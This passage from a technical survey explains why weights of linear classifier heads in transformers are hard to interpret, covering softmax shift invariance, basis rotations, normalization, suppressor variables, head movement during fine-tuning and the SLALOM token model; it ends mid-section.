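Training does not choose a sensible shift on its own. Varno, May Petry and colleagues (2020) write out the gradient for a softmax head in *Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation*. Each class's weights move along the pooled vector in proportion to the error for that class, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. The labels and the probabilities each sum to one over the classes, so the errors sum to zero, and so do the updates. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the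 average weight vector at its random starting value. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, can reduce this average, and optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately can change it when there are more than two classes.

If the two weight vectors of a binary head start as independent random draws, their average and half their difference have the same typical length. The average cannot affect a prediction, but at the start of training it accounts for about half the variance in an uncentred word score.

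### Changing the basis

The coordinates of a transformer's vectors are also partly arbitrary. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT*, their paper on shrinking language models, that one can multiply the vectors throughout a suitable transformer by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, so QQᵀ is the identity) without changing its logits. To do this, one multiplies every embedding by Q, adjusts the matrices in each layer so that they undo Q when they read a vector and reapply it when they write one, and transforms the head to match.

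In the two-dimensional example, take the rotation that sends (x, y) to (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y). The weight vector (3, −1) becomes (1, −3), and the embedding of "superb" changes from (0.5, −0.5) to (−0.1, −0.7). The largest weight was on the first coordinate and is now on the second, with the opposite sign. But the dot product for "superb" is −0.1 + 2.1 = 2.0, as before, and for "dull" it is still −1.4. In general

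(e_v Q) · (w_c Q) = e_v QQᵀ w_cᵀ = e_v · w_c

An explanation such as "coordinate 17 has the largest weight" fails this check. The vocabulary reading passes because it uses only dot products between vectors that rotate together. The position reading passes for the same reason, since the final states also rotate.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested this on real models using changes of basis that only reorder the coordinates and flip some signs. In four text generators, the logits changed by only about 0.00002, a rounding error, but the ten coordinates with the highest attribution scores shared no indices with the original ten. Undoing the relabelling restored all ten. Coordinate numbers are still useful for comparing models trained further from the same checkpoint, which Sweeney found kept between 96.2% and 100% of their coordinates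 in place. Separately pretrained models had only a few matching coordinates.

### The condition that normalization imposes

Free rotation requires a particular kind of normalization. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation preserves the vector's size, so it doesn't affect the division, but it mixes coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney proves that if the gains are left in place and no two coordinates have matching gains in every normalization layer, the only permitted orthogonal changes are reorderings and sign flips. The condition on matching gains holds in five public models.

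BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which a general rotation would move. LayerNorm permits only reordering the coordinates and flipping the signs of all of them at once. When Sweeney reordered BERT's coordinates, the logits changed by about 0.00002, but flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2 changed its logits by 105.8.

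Ashkboos and colleagues remove the obstacle by rewriting the network without changing the function it computes. They multiply the gains into the matrices that follow each normalization, including the head, and build the mean subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the residual connections. The remaining normalization has no parameters and permits any rotation.

The same rewriting shows that a vocabulary reading must use the weights multiplied by the gains of the last normalization before the head. Suppose the head is strictly linear, the gains are (1, 1), and the weights for "positive" are (3, −1). Gains of (3, 0.5) with weights of (1, −2) give the same logits, because the model uses only the products. But the dot product for "cast" computed from the weights alone changes from +0.2 to −0.6.

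In a LayerNorm model, a word's raw score also depends on the mean of its embedding, even though normalization removes that mean. Adding 1 to every coordinate of the embedding of "dull" has no effect on the model, but it raises the score by the sum of the weights, here 3 − 1 = 2, from −1.4 to +0.6. Subtracting each embedding's mean prevents this. The size of the scores is also arbitrary in models that normalize every vector before using it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that parameter-free RMSNorm cancels any common scale factor in the vectors it receives. Doubling all the embeddings, along with everything the layers add to them, therefore doubles every vocabulary score without changing the predictions or the order of the words.

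Even with these corrections, the vocabulary reading fails for BERT's own classifier because of its pooler. Swapping two of the pooler's outputs, along with the classification weights that multiply them, leaves every logit unchanged but changes the weights' dot products with the embeddings, because the embeddings stay the same. The vocabulary reading is therefore stable under a change of basis only if the head's input is in the same vector space as the embeddings.

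A quantity that passes the rotation check may still not be determined by the model's behaviour. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models of any design end in linear heads and give identical scores, one invertible linear map relates their final states and a matching map relates their heads. If the heads are followed by a softmax and only the probabilities are identical, the heads may also differ by the common shift v. The linear map may stretch and skew as well as rotate, and it need not apply to the embeddings. Two models that agree on every text can therefore have different values of w_c · e_v, even after all the corrections.

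The theorem assumes that the head has as many independent weight vectors as the final state has dimensions, which is plausible for a head with 30,000 output words. With two classes, the output depends only on the difference between the two weight vectors, which is one direction. If the final state has 768 dimensions, it can vary in the other 767 without changing the output.

### A large weight on an uninformative word

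Even if the shift and the basis are fixed, readers may misinterpret a weight. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings, where researchers had taken large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. A classifier may give a large weight to a measurement that contains no information about the task, because subtracting it removes noise from another measurement. Statisticians call such a measurement a suppressor variable.

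A bag-of-words model can have one too. Suppose reviewers use "great" either as praise or in the phrase "a great deal", which is equally common in good and bad reviews, and that "deal" occurs only in that phrase. Call the number of praising uses the signal s and the number of uses in the phrase the noise d. The two word counts are

x₁ (count of "great") = s + d

x₂ (count of "deal") = d

The weights w = (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. "Deal" gets a negative weight equal in magnitude to that of "great", although it is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones.

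Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts the signal from the data. They contrast it with the activation pattern a, which describes how strongly each feature varies with the extracted signal. For a single output the conversion is

a = Σ_x w / var(w · x)

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose s has a variance of 0.4, d has a variance of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then x₁ has a variance of 0.5, x₂ has a variance of 0.1, and their covariance is 0.1. Multiplying out gives

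Σ_x w = (0.5 − 0.1, 0.1 − 0.1) = (0.4, 0)

The output has a variance of 0.4, so the pattern is (1, 0). "Great" carries the signal and "deal" does not.

A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the mean of the first feature, which is +1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The first feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second feature, which has no class information, twice the weight of the first. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

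Filters and patterns agree only if the features are uncorrelated. Word counts are usually correlated, and the coordinates of a transformer's pooled vector probably are too. *IsoBN* (2020), which studied how BERT-like models behave in fine-tuning, found that a few principal components (directions along which many coordinates vary together) usually contributed most of the prediction.

The filter, though, is the right choice for explaining the model. Suppose a review uses "great" once as praise and once in "great deal". It contains "great" twice and "deal" once, so with weights of 1 and −1 its score is 1. Deleting "deal" raises the score to 2, as its weight implies, but its pattern value of zero implies no change. The pattern can also give a positive value to a word that doesn't affect the score. For example, "masterpiece" might have a weight of zero but tend to occur in reviews that praise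 with "great". Its covariance with the score would then give it a positive pattern value, even though deleting it wouldn't change the score. Haufe and colleagues describe filters as showing how to combine the features, and patterns as showing where the signal is.

The suppressor problem makes weights a poor guide to the data, but not unfaithful. A reader who sees "deal" near the top of a list for negative reviews may wrongly conclude that critics who dislike a film write about deals, or that the list is broken. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the weight for "deal" is faithful but not plausible.

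### How far the head moves in fine-tuning

The algebra does not determine what training does in practice. The available measurements suggest that fine-tuning often barely changes the direction of the head's weights. If it reliably turned them towards the embeddings of useful words, the freedom to choose other weights would matter less.

*IsoBN* compared the head's weights before and after fine-tuning. For RoBERTa on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the cosine similarity between the random initial weights and the final weights was 0.9997, an angle of 1.4 degrees. The paper concludes that initialization almost determines the final classifier. The weights probably change so little because fine-tuning uses a small learning rate to suit the pretrained network. For example, *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2022)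 fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at a rate of 0.00001 on most tasks but used a rate fifty times higher when training only the head.

A vocabulary ranking may not be random even if training turned the head's weight vector by only 1.4 degrees. That turn adds a perpendicular component of about 0.024 times the vector's length. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random weight vector and an embedding is typically about 0.036 in magnitude, so the added component could reorder the words if it pointed along their embeddings. Otherwise, the ranking would stay close to the untrained head's. Ranking the vocabulary by the difference between the final and starting weights would distinguish the two cases, but this requires a saved copy of the untrained head.

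### How the starting head shapes the features

If the head stays still, the layers beneath it, often called the body, have to do the learning. Varno and colleagues give the relevant formula. The gradient that reaches the pooled vector is the prediction error multiplied by the head's weights. Take a positive review to which the two-class head above gives a probability of 0.69. The errors are +0.31 for "positive" and −0.31 for "negative", so training pushes the pooled vector in the direction

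0.31 × (1.5, −0.5) − 0.31 × (−1.5, 0.5) = (0.93, −0.31)

The gradient that the head sends to the body is the difference between the head's two weight vectors, scaled down. If the head starts out random, the direction of that difference is random too, and the body learns to place positive reviews on one side of it and negative reviews on the other. Varno and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, considered this harmful because a random head can damage what the body learned in pretraining. They start the head at zero instead, so the body gets no gradient at first and the head begins to learn before the features change.

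Later experiments confirm that the starting head changes the features. In *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained only the head for varying lengths of time, then fine-tuned the whole network. The longer the head had trained, the smaller the error at the start of fine-tuning and the less the features moved. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they used seven lengths of head training and paired every final head with every final body, making 49 models. Bodies that had started with an untrained or barely trained head worked badly with heads from other runs, while those that had started with a well-trained head worked with nearly all of them. So when the head starts out random, its final weights can be interpreted only together with the body they were trained with.

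Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in a text transformer. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one implies the other, the input to the head moved an average distance of 42.5 with a random starting head and 36.7 with one trained beforehand. Accuracy barely changed. Over nine tasks, the average score was 87.0 with the random head and 86.7 with the trained one, while a head first trained together with a small part of the network reached 87.9. Their heads had two layers, so these results are not direct evidence about linear heads. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses linear heads and also concludes that training the head beforehand reduces the distortion of the features, which it attributes partly to growth in the length of the head's weights. For image models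 with a language component, *Lipsum-FT* (2024) compared heads that started at zero, from prior training and from text descriptions of the classes, and also reports that the starting head considerably influenced the results.

How much the body has to change depends on the encoder. When Yang and colleagues froze RoBERTa-large and trained only the head, the average score fell to 65.8. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports much smaller gaps between head-only training and full fine-tuning, with up to 8,192 labelled examples. A trained head on a frozen encoder scored 87.9% on the film-review dataset SST-2, against 94.2% for full fine-tuning, and 96.8% against 97.4% on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. Another kind of classifier, built on the same frozen encoder without gradient training, reached 95.3% on SST-2, so the encoder's output already contained the information that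 the linear head missed. If the body is frozen, everything learned about the task must be in the head's weights. This makes them more useful to interpret than the nearly random head weights of a fully fine-tuned model, but the classifier may be less accurate.

### Classifiers with a head that never trains

A more direct test is to freeze the random head and train everything else, as Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) did for image networks in *Fix your classifier*. They replaced the final layer's trained weights with fixed, random orthogonal vectors and scaled the features to unit length. In that layer, they trained only one scale factor and the biases.

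| Network and dataset | Accuracy with trained head | Accuracy with fixed head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet169, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

The largest loss is half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the network with the trained head fitted its training images more closely but did no better on new images.

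Language modelling was the exception. When Hoffer and colleagues fixed both the embeddings and the word-predicting head of a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, random vectors gave poor results. Fixed vectors from word2vec, which places words with similar uses close together, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 74.1 to 81.2. They suggest that related words need related weight vectors, which random orthogonal vectors cannot provide. This matters less for a classifier with two or three distinct labels than for a head with tens of thousands of overlapping ones.

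Transformers also seem to work with a fixed head. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trained a small image transformer with three blocks and fixed its final layer to a simplex ETF, a set of equally long vectors spread as far apart as possible, without a significant drop in performance. For text classifiers, the closest evidence is the measurement in *IsoBN*, where the head turned by 1.4 degrees during ordinary fine-tuning and so was nearly frozen. That measurement did not compare frozen and trained heads.

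The vocabulary reading also depends on the embeddings, which can be arbitrary too. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) trained transformer language models on frozen embeddings made from random black-and-white pixels. The models still learned, though five to ten times more slowly. In such a model, words with similar meanings need not have similar embeddings, so the layers above must supply the meaning. Ordinary pretrained embeddings do have semantic structure, but the result shows that a transformer can work without it at the input.

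### What a matched head and body imply for token readings

Zhou and Klindt's theory explains why so many heads work. They assume that the true class probabilities depend on some underlying properties z of the input through a matrix W\*, followed by a softmax. If the final state has enough dimensions, every optimal network computes a linear function of z, written Az, plus a component that the head ignores. With U for the head's weights, the condition is

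UA = W\*

Training determines the product of the head's weights and the body's output, but not either factor separately. Suppose z is the strength of a review's praise and the best logit difference is 2z. A head with the difference vector (3, −1) produces this if the body outputs (⅔z, 0), and a head with (−1, 3) produces it if the body outputs (−2z, 0). Both give the same probabilities, and we can't infer anything about praise from either difference vector alone.

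In some architectures, the vocabulary reading can be exact even with a random head. In the simple model that adds up embeddings and has no layers in between, training with a frozen random head would move the embedding of "superb" until its dot product with the head reached the right value. In a transformer, the layers can instead learn to rotate a direction that already distinguishes praise from criticism towards the head's direction, so the embedding of "superb" may hardly move. Tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning texts get no gradient through the input, so their scores reflect pretraining and the random head.

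Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random head would expose this failure. The cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions is between −0.07 and 0.07 about 95% of the time, so the two heads would almost always start nearly at right angles. If both heads stay close to their starting points and the layers adapt to them, the two vocabulary rankings will be almost unrelated, even if the classifiers agree on nearly every text. If the rankings agree, training must have aligned the head and the embeddings in both runs.

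The position reading is less vulnerable because it applies the head to final states, which training has adapted to that head. With mean pooling, every final state contributes to the logit and receives gradient, so the head's direction has meaning at every position. With first-token pooling, only the first final state contributes to the logit, so any agreement with the head at other positions must come from the layers that all positions share.

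## Proofs that attention breaks fixed token weights

Even if training aligned the head's weights with the embeddings, attention would still make a word's effect on the logit depend on the rest of the text. Two mathematical papers study this dependence in simplified transformers. One derives formulas for a single layer, and the other proves that a broad class of transformers cannot behave like a bag-of-words model.

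### One attention layer under a linear head

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a classifier with one attention layer and a linear head, but no residual connections or feed-forward networks. The model multiplies each token's embedding e_t, which includes its position, by two matrices. One product is the key k_t = W_k e_t, which determines how much attention the token attracts. The other is the value vector v_t = W_v e_t, the content that attention passes on. The classification token supplies a query vector q, and the attention weight of token t is

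α_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_s exp(q · k_s / √d)

where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The head multiplies the weighted average of the value vectors by its weight vector w:

f = w · Σ_t α_t v_t = Σ_t α_t u_t, with u_t = w · v_t

The model predicts "positive" when f is above zero.

Apart from the effect of position, u_t is a fixed token weight. It corresponds to the vocabulary reading, except that the embedding is multiplied by W_v before the head is applied. The plain dot product w · e_v isn't defined in the model that Lopardo and colleagues trained, because its embeddings have 128 coordinates and its value vectors have 64. The full model also runs several attention operations in parallel and averages their outputs. Each operation has its own matrices and its own part of the head's weights, so a word has one value of u_t per operation, and the relative influence of these values changes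 from text to text.

For a single attention operation, and any token other than the classification token, the gradient is

∂f/∂e_t = α_t W_vᵀ w + (α_t/√d) (u_t − f) W_kᵀ q

The first term is the direct effect of a small change in the embedding, which changes the token's value vector and so changes the output in proportion to the token's attention weight. The second term arises because the same change also alters the token's key, which shifts attention between that token and all the others. Extra attention to the token raises the output only if u_t is above f, the current average.

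Suppose the word "fine" has u_t = 0.5. More attention to "fine" raises the output in a review where the output is −1, but lowers it in a review where the output is 1.5. A fixed token weight captures only W_vᵀ w, which gives u_t when multiplied by the embedding. It has the same sign in both reviews because it leaves out the attention weight and the second term.

Lopardo and colleagues also derive a formula for LIME, with a placeholder standing in for each removed word. For a word j that occurs once, and again a single attention operation,

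LIME weight of j ≈ 3/2 · (α_j u_j − α*_j u*_j)

Here u*_j is the placeholder's score at the same position, and α*_j is the attention it would receive there if placeholders replaced every word. The derivation assumes that a long text of distinct words is followed by a much longer stretch of padding, and that no token receives far more attention than the rest. The factor 3/2 doesn't affect the ranking.

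This formula contains the direct effect but not the full shift in attention. If every token, including placeholders and padding, had a score of 1, the output would be 1 for any text, and LIME would give every word a weight of zero. But the formula gives 3/2 · (α_j − α*_j), which is zero only if the word and the placeholder receive equal attention. The missing part is proportional to f, so it is smallest for texts near the class boundary. Lopardo and colleagues report that the formula closely matches LIME's actual weights on a 99-token film review. Over their test set of 25,000 reviews, the Euclidean distance between predicted and actual weights averaged 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the weights.

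Both formulas show that the head's weights are necessary to explain this model, though not sufficient. Attention weights alone don't include w, so ranking tokens by them can place a token high even when u_t is zero and the token adds nothing to the sum. In one example from the paper, attention ranked "popular" first, unlike every other method.

The formulas do not extend to deeper models. Lopardo and colleagues trained a six-layer version that classified 82.2% of reviews correctly. On one review, they compared LIME's weights with the first layer's average attention and found a correlation of −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the weights.

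### Why repeating a word does not raise the score

This one-layer model outputs a weighted average, which does not grow as a sum does. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into a proof about transformers with feed-forward networks and residual connections. They consider texts that repeat one token, such as "superb" and "superb superb", and follow the text with k copies through one layer.

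With no position vectors, all k embeddings are the same vector e. All the keys are therefore the same, each copy has the same exponential in the softmax, and each gets an attention weight of 1/k. The value vectors are also identical, so the attention output is

Σ_j (1/k) v = v

whatever k is. The residual connection adds e, which doesn't depend on k either. Everything after that, including the feed-forward network and the head, receives the same input for one copy as for fifty, and must return the same score. An additive model returns b + k·w(superb), which changes with k unless the word's weight is zero.

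The argument also covers additive models that give a token a different weight at each position. Adding a jth copy of a token changes such a model's score by the token's weight at position j. The transformer's score stays the same, so this weight must be zero at every position after the first. The remaining additive models are constant or depend only on the first token.

Several attention operations in parallel make no difference, because each returns the same output for every k. More layers make no difference either, because the first layer turns identical vectors into identical vectors whose value doesn't depend on k, and the same then holds for every later layer. In text generators such as GPT-2, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, position i attends to i copies with weight 1/i each, and the average is still v. The proof assumes that the head uses the first or last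 final state, but it would also work for mean pooling, since the mean of identical states is the same state.

The cause is the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence of ten, drawn from an alphabet of 32. Without the softmax, a model with embeddings of at least 32 dimensions could do this with a single hidden unit in its feed-forward network. With the softmax, the model came close to 100% accuracy only when the embedding and the hidden layer each had more than 32 dimensions.

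### The special token, position vectors and depth

The proof leaves out the classification token and the position vectors that real classifiers use. Leemann and colleagues argue that neither matters much in practice, but this argument is weaker than the proof.

The proofs treat the classification token as an ordinary token. Their argument requires identical tokens, so it does not apply to a text that consists of a classification token and k copies of "superb". If all tokens attract attention equally, the classification token gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), from which the length can be computed. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses the same quantity, computed with uniform attention and a start token, to build transformers that compare counts. Behrens and colleagues found that trained models use it too. With a start token added, a softmax model with only two hidden units reached 99.9% accuracy,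 and its attention on the start token indicated the count.

Position vectors also make the copies distinguishable. In GPT-2, the last token's position vector gives the length of the text, and the residual connection can carry it to the next layer. Leemann and colleagues concede that a transformer could use this information in theory, but argue that it would have to undo the softmax for every possible input. They argue that a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens allow far more inputs than BERT's feed-forward networks, with 3,072 hidden units each, could handle.

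The network need not store a separate answer for each input, although that comparison assumes it must. Attention can supply the sum of the token weights divided by n + 1, where n is the number of words, and also 1/(n + 1). The network then divides the first by the second, which is the same operation for every text with those two numbers. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study a related problem, counting how often the last token occurs in a text. They prove that a feed-forward network can recover the count from a softmax average if its width grows linearly, not exponentially, with the length of the text, and that this method needs at least linear growth. They also show that the weights or the embedding dimension must grow for accurate counting, which may make such solutions hard to learn.

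The proof holds for any number of layers, as long as the tokens are identical. Once a special token or position vectors break that symmetry in the first layer, later layers can use the difference. So no proof rules out additive scores for standard models, and whether training finds them is an empirical question.

### A value and an importance for each token

If one number per token is too few, two may be enough. Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, which gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t). The score of a text is the average of the values, weighted by importance:

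F = Σ_i α_i v(t_i), with α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

For two classes, F is the difference between the logits. Only differences between importances affect F, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances at a chosen constant. The one-layer classifier above has the same form if it uses one attention operation and no position vectors, with u_t as the value and q · k_t/√d as the importance.

Suppose "good" has a value of 2 and an importance of 0, and "not" has a value of −1 and an importance of ln 3. The exponentials of the importances are 1 and 3, so "not" gets three quarters of the weight in "not good".

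| Text | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| good good | ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 | 2 |
| not | 1 × (−1) | −1 |
| not good | ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 2 | −0.25 |

By value, "good" ranks first, with 2 against −1. Deletion reverses the order. Removing "not" from "not good" raises the score from −0.25 to 2, a change of 2.25, while removing "good" lowers it to −1, a change of only 0.75. The value describes what a word does alone, and the importance determines how far it overrides its neighbours. In general, the effect of token i's presence is

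F(x) − F(x without i) = α_i (v(t_i) − F(x)) / (1 − α_i)

The difference between value and output is the same quantity that governs the shift in attention in the gradient formula.

To compare SLALOM with methods that give one score per token, Leemann and colleagues also compute a combined score, v(t)·exp(s(t)). They start from the derivative of F with respect to a token's presence, α_i (v(t_i) − F), and drop F because it is the same for all tokens. But the derivative subtracts F before multiplying by α_i, so dropping F can change the order of the tokens and even the sign of a score. The combined score is therefore a heuristic for ranking tokens. For "fine", with a value of 0.5 in a review that scores 1.5, the combined score is positive although the derivative is negative. In "not good", the combined scores are 2 and −3, while the derivatives are equal in size, at 0.56 and −0.56.

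SLALOM's scores can be recovered exactly from a model that follows it. Each token's value is the model's output for that token alone, and texts of two tokens give the importances. In the example, the outputs 2, −1 and −0.25 imply that "not" has a weight of (−0.25 − 2)/(−1 − 2) = 0.75, so the difference in importance is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3. Recovering the scores for a vocabulary of V tokens takes 2V − 1 model runs. Leemann and colleagues also prove, by constructing the weights, that a transformer can represent any SLALOM.

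SLALOM's weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest token values in the text, so if "not" and "bad" both have negative values, "not bad" must score below zero. SLALOM also ignores word order, as a bag-of-words model does.

### Transformers trained on additive data

Leemann and colleagues tested whether standard transformers learn additive scores, using texts generated from ten words with known weights, from −1.5 for "worst" to +1.5 for "perfect", with four neutral words such as "the". The texts averaged 15 words, with a maximum of 30. They drew each text's label at random, with log-odds equal to the sum of its word weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts, with position vectors and, for the BERT models, the classification token.

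They then gave the models "perfect" repeated a growing number of times. The correct score rises by 1.5 with each copy. Ordinary feed-forward networks trained on the same data roughly matched this increase, but the transformers' scores stayed almost constant, even with more layers. A four-layer BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6, "worst worst" at −2.5 and "worst perfect" at 0.0. Additive weights cannot fit these scores, even if they depend on position. The second "perfect" adds nothing, so "perfect" must have a weight of zero in second place, and "worst perfect" should score −2.6 rather than 0.0.

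The same failure affects attribution methods. SHAP should assign 1.5 to every copy of "perfect". It came close for a feed-forward network, but for BERT and GPT-2 its scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The scores describe the trained transformers, which had not learned the rule that generated the data.

These tests use texts very unlike the training data, where one word in twenty was "perfect" and texts of one or two words almost never occurred. The gap is smaller on typical texts. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model and a SLALOM to the scores of transformers with 1, 2, 6 and 12 layers on 10,000 new texts from the same source.

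| Transformer | Mean squared error, linear model | Mean squared error, SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.26–0.51 | 0.07–0.24 |
| DistilBERT | 0.28–0.51 | 0.11–0.28 |
| GPT-2 | 0.20–0.33 | 0.17–0.22 |

SLALOM had the lower error in all twelve cases, though only slightly for GPT-2 with one or two layers. The true scores in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' scores vary about as much, the linear model accounts for more than nine tenths of their variation. A fit this close is expected if the texts have similar lengths, because an average over about 15 words is then nearly the sum divided by 15.

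Leemann and colleagues used a second dataset to test whether known SLALOM scores can be recovered from a trained transformer. The dataset had up to 200 words with assigned values and importances, and a SLALOM determined the labels. After training, they fitted a new SLALOM to each transformer's outputs. Its mean squared error against the true scores was at most 0.0002 for texts and at most 0.017 for values and importances. Transformers can evidently learn a SLALOM when the data follow one. The result is weaker evidence about classifiers trained on ordinary language, which doesn't come from a SLALOM.

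### Comparisons on real reviews

Leemann and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 5,000 IMDB film reviews and six-layer ones on 5,000 Yelp reviews. They fitted a separate SLALOM to each review, using the model's scores either for random pairs of tokens from the review, which is faster, or for the review with up to five random tokens removed.

The most direct test of an additive explanation is whether it predicts how much the model's score changes when tokens are removed. The SLALOM paper ran this test by removing up to ten random tokens. The version of SLALOM fitted to deletions had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. LIME, SHAP and LRP, read as additive models, had similar errors to one another. Part of SLALOM's advantage may come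 from its fitting sample, which resembled the test, whereas LIME by default removes any number of words, up to the whole text.

Deletion tests, which depend only on the ranking, gave different results. The table shows averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with SLALOM represented by its combined scores. The deletion columns report comprehensiveness averaged over successive removals. The Naive Bayes column gives the scores' rank correlation with the word weights of a bag-of-words model for IMDB. The last column gives the probability that a word people marked as relevant in a Yelp review scores higher than an unmarked one; random guessing would give 0.5.

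| Method | Deletion, IMDB | Deletion, Yelp | Naive Bayes | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, fitted to pairs | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| SLALOM, fitted to deletions | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 | – |
| SHAP | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

SHAP matched the best SLALOM version on IMDB and beat both versions on Yelp. LIME's low averages come largely from GPT-2, since with BERT on IMDB it scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the SLALOM version fitted to deletions. Additive methods therefore ranked tokens well even though an exact additive model is impossible. In practice, SLALOM better predicted the size of a change and ran faster than LIME and SHAP. With 5,000 model runs per text, the faster SLALOM version took 2.0 seconds, LIME 3.9 and SHAP 11.6. LRP took 0.02 seconds.

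The other two columns provide little evidence about faithfulness. Naive Bayes weights come from how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, so they describe the data, much like the activation patterns of Haufe and colleagues. Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility. The comparison does suggest that the two SLALOM scores carry different information. Values correlated more strongly with the Naive Bayes weights than importances did (0.64 against 0.34 on average), while importances were slightly better at predicting human attention (0.724 against 0.716). On Mamba, a language model that doesn't use softmax attention, the importances did worse than guessing (0.44), but the values still had some predictive power (0.62).

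In one case study, Leemann and colleagues computed SLALOM scores for about 1,200 tokens from 15 reviews and found words with high importance and unexpectedly negative values, including "anyway", "somehow", "probably" and "surprised". Four small edits to a review, such as adding some of these words, changed BERT's classification from positive to negative while leaving the content essentially the same. Token scores can therefore predict how a classifier will respond to new text, at least in a chosen example.

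### Additive explanations of a single text

Leemann and colleagues prove that no single set of token weights can match the model on every text up to the maximum length. They conclude that this casts doubt on LIME, SHAP and other additive explanations, but most of these methods don't require one set of weights to fit every text. An explanation of one prediction needs to match the model only on variations of one text.

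In the "not good" example, an additive model with a constant of 1.25 and weights of +0.75 for "good" and −2.25 for "not" gives the exact scores of 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −0.25 for "not good". The weights are the deletion effects calculated above. The additive model fails only when the text changes in some way other than deletion. For example, it scores "good good" at 2.75, while SLALOM gives 2.

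How well an additive approximation works on longer texts depends on how much of the weight the deleted tokens hold. For example, a SLALOM might give all tokens equal importance, two of them a value of 2 and the rest a value of 0. In a text of 20 tokens, the score is 0.2. Deleting one positive token lowers it by 0.095, and deleting both lowers it by 0.2, close to the 0.19 obtained by adding the two separate drops. In a text of three tokens, the score is 1.33. Deleting one positive token lowers it by 0.33, and deleting both lowers it by 1.33, twice the sum of the separate drops.

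Long texts don't make additive explanations more accurate if the test removes most of the words. When only one positive token remains from the 20, the score rises to 2, but adding up the effects of the single deletions predicts 0.29. Additive explanations should therefore do better on comprehensiveness with few deletions than on sufficiency, which keeps only a few tokens.

Masking avoids the change in length that the proof depends on. If the mask token receives as much attention as the word it replaces, the other tokens keep their attention weights, and a one-layer average is exactly additive in the words that remain. In a trained model, the mask may receive more or less attention than the word, and later layers can add interactions, so the accuracy of the additive approximation has to be measured for each classifier.

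The proof also does not directly affect the position reading, which applies the head to final states that already depend on the whole text. However, it is a reason not to treat those scores as amounts that deleting the tokens would remove. The proof is a bigger problem for the vocabulary reading, which needs the same weights to work in every text. In the example with equal importances, a positive token has a value of 2 in both texts, but deleting it lowers the score by 0.33 in the short text and by 0.095 in the long one. In a text whose other tokens all had a value of 3, deleting it would raise the score.

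## How much of each token reaches the head

A position reading's scores describe the tokens only if each final state affects the prediction and mainly represents its own token. Pooling determines whether a state affects the prediction, and researchers have used several methods to measure how much of a state comes from its own token.

### What pooling passes to the head

With mean pooling and a strictly linear head, the logit is exactly the average of the position scores:

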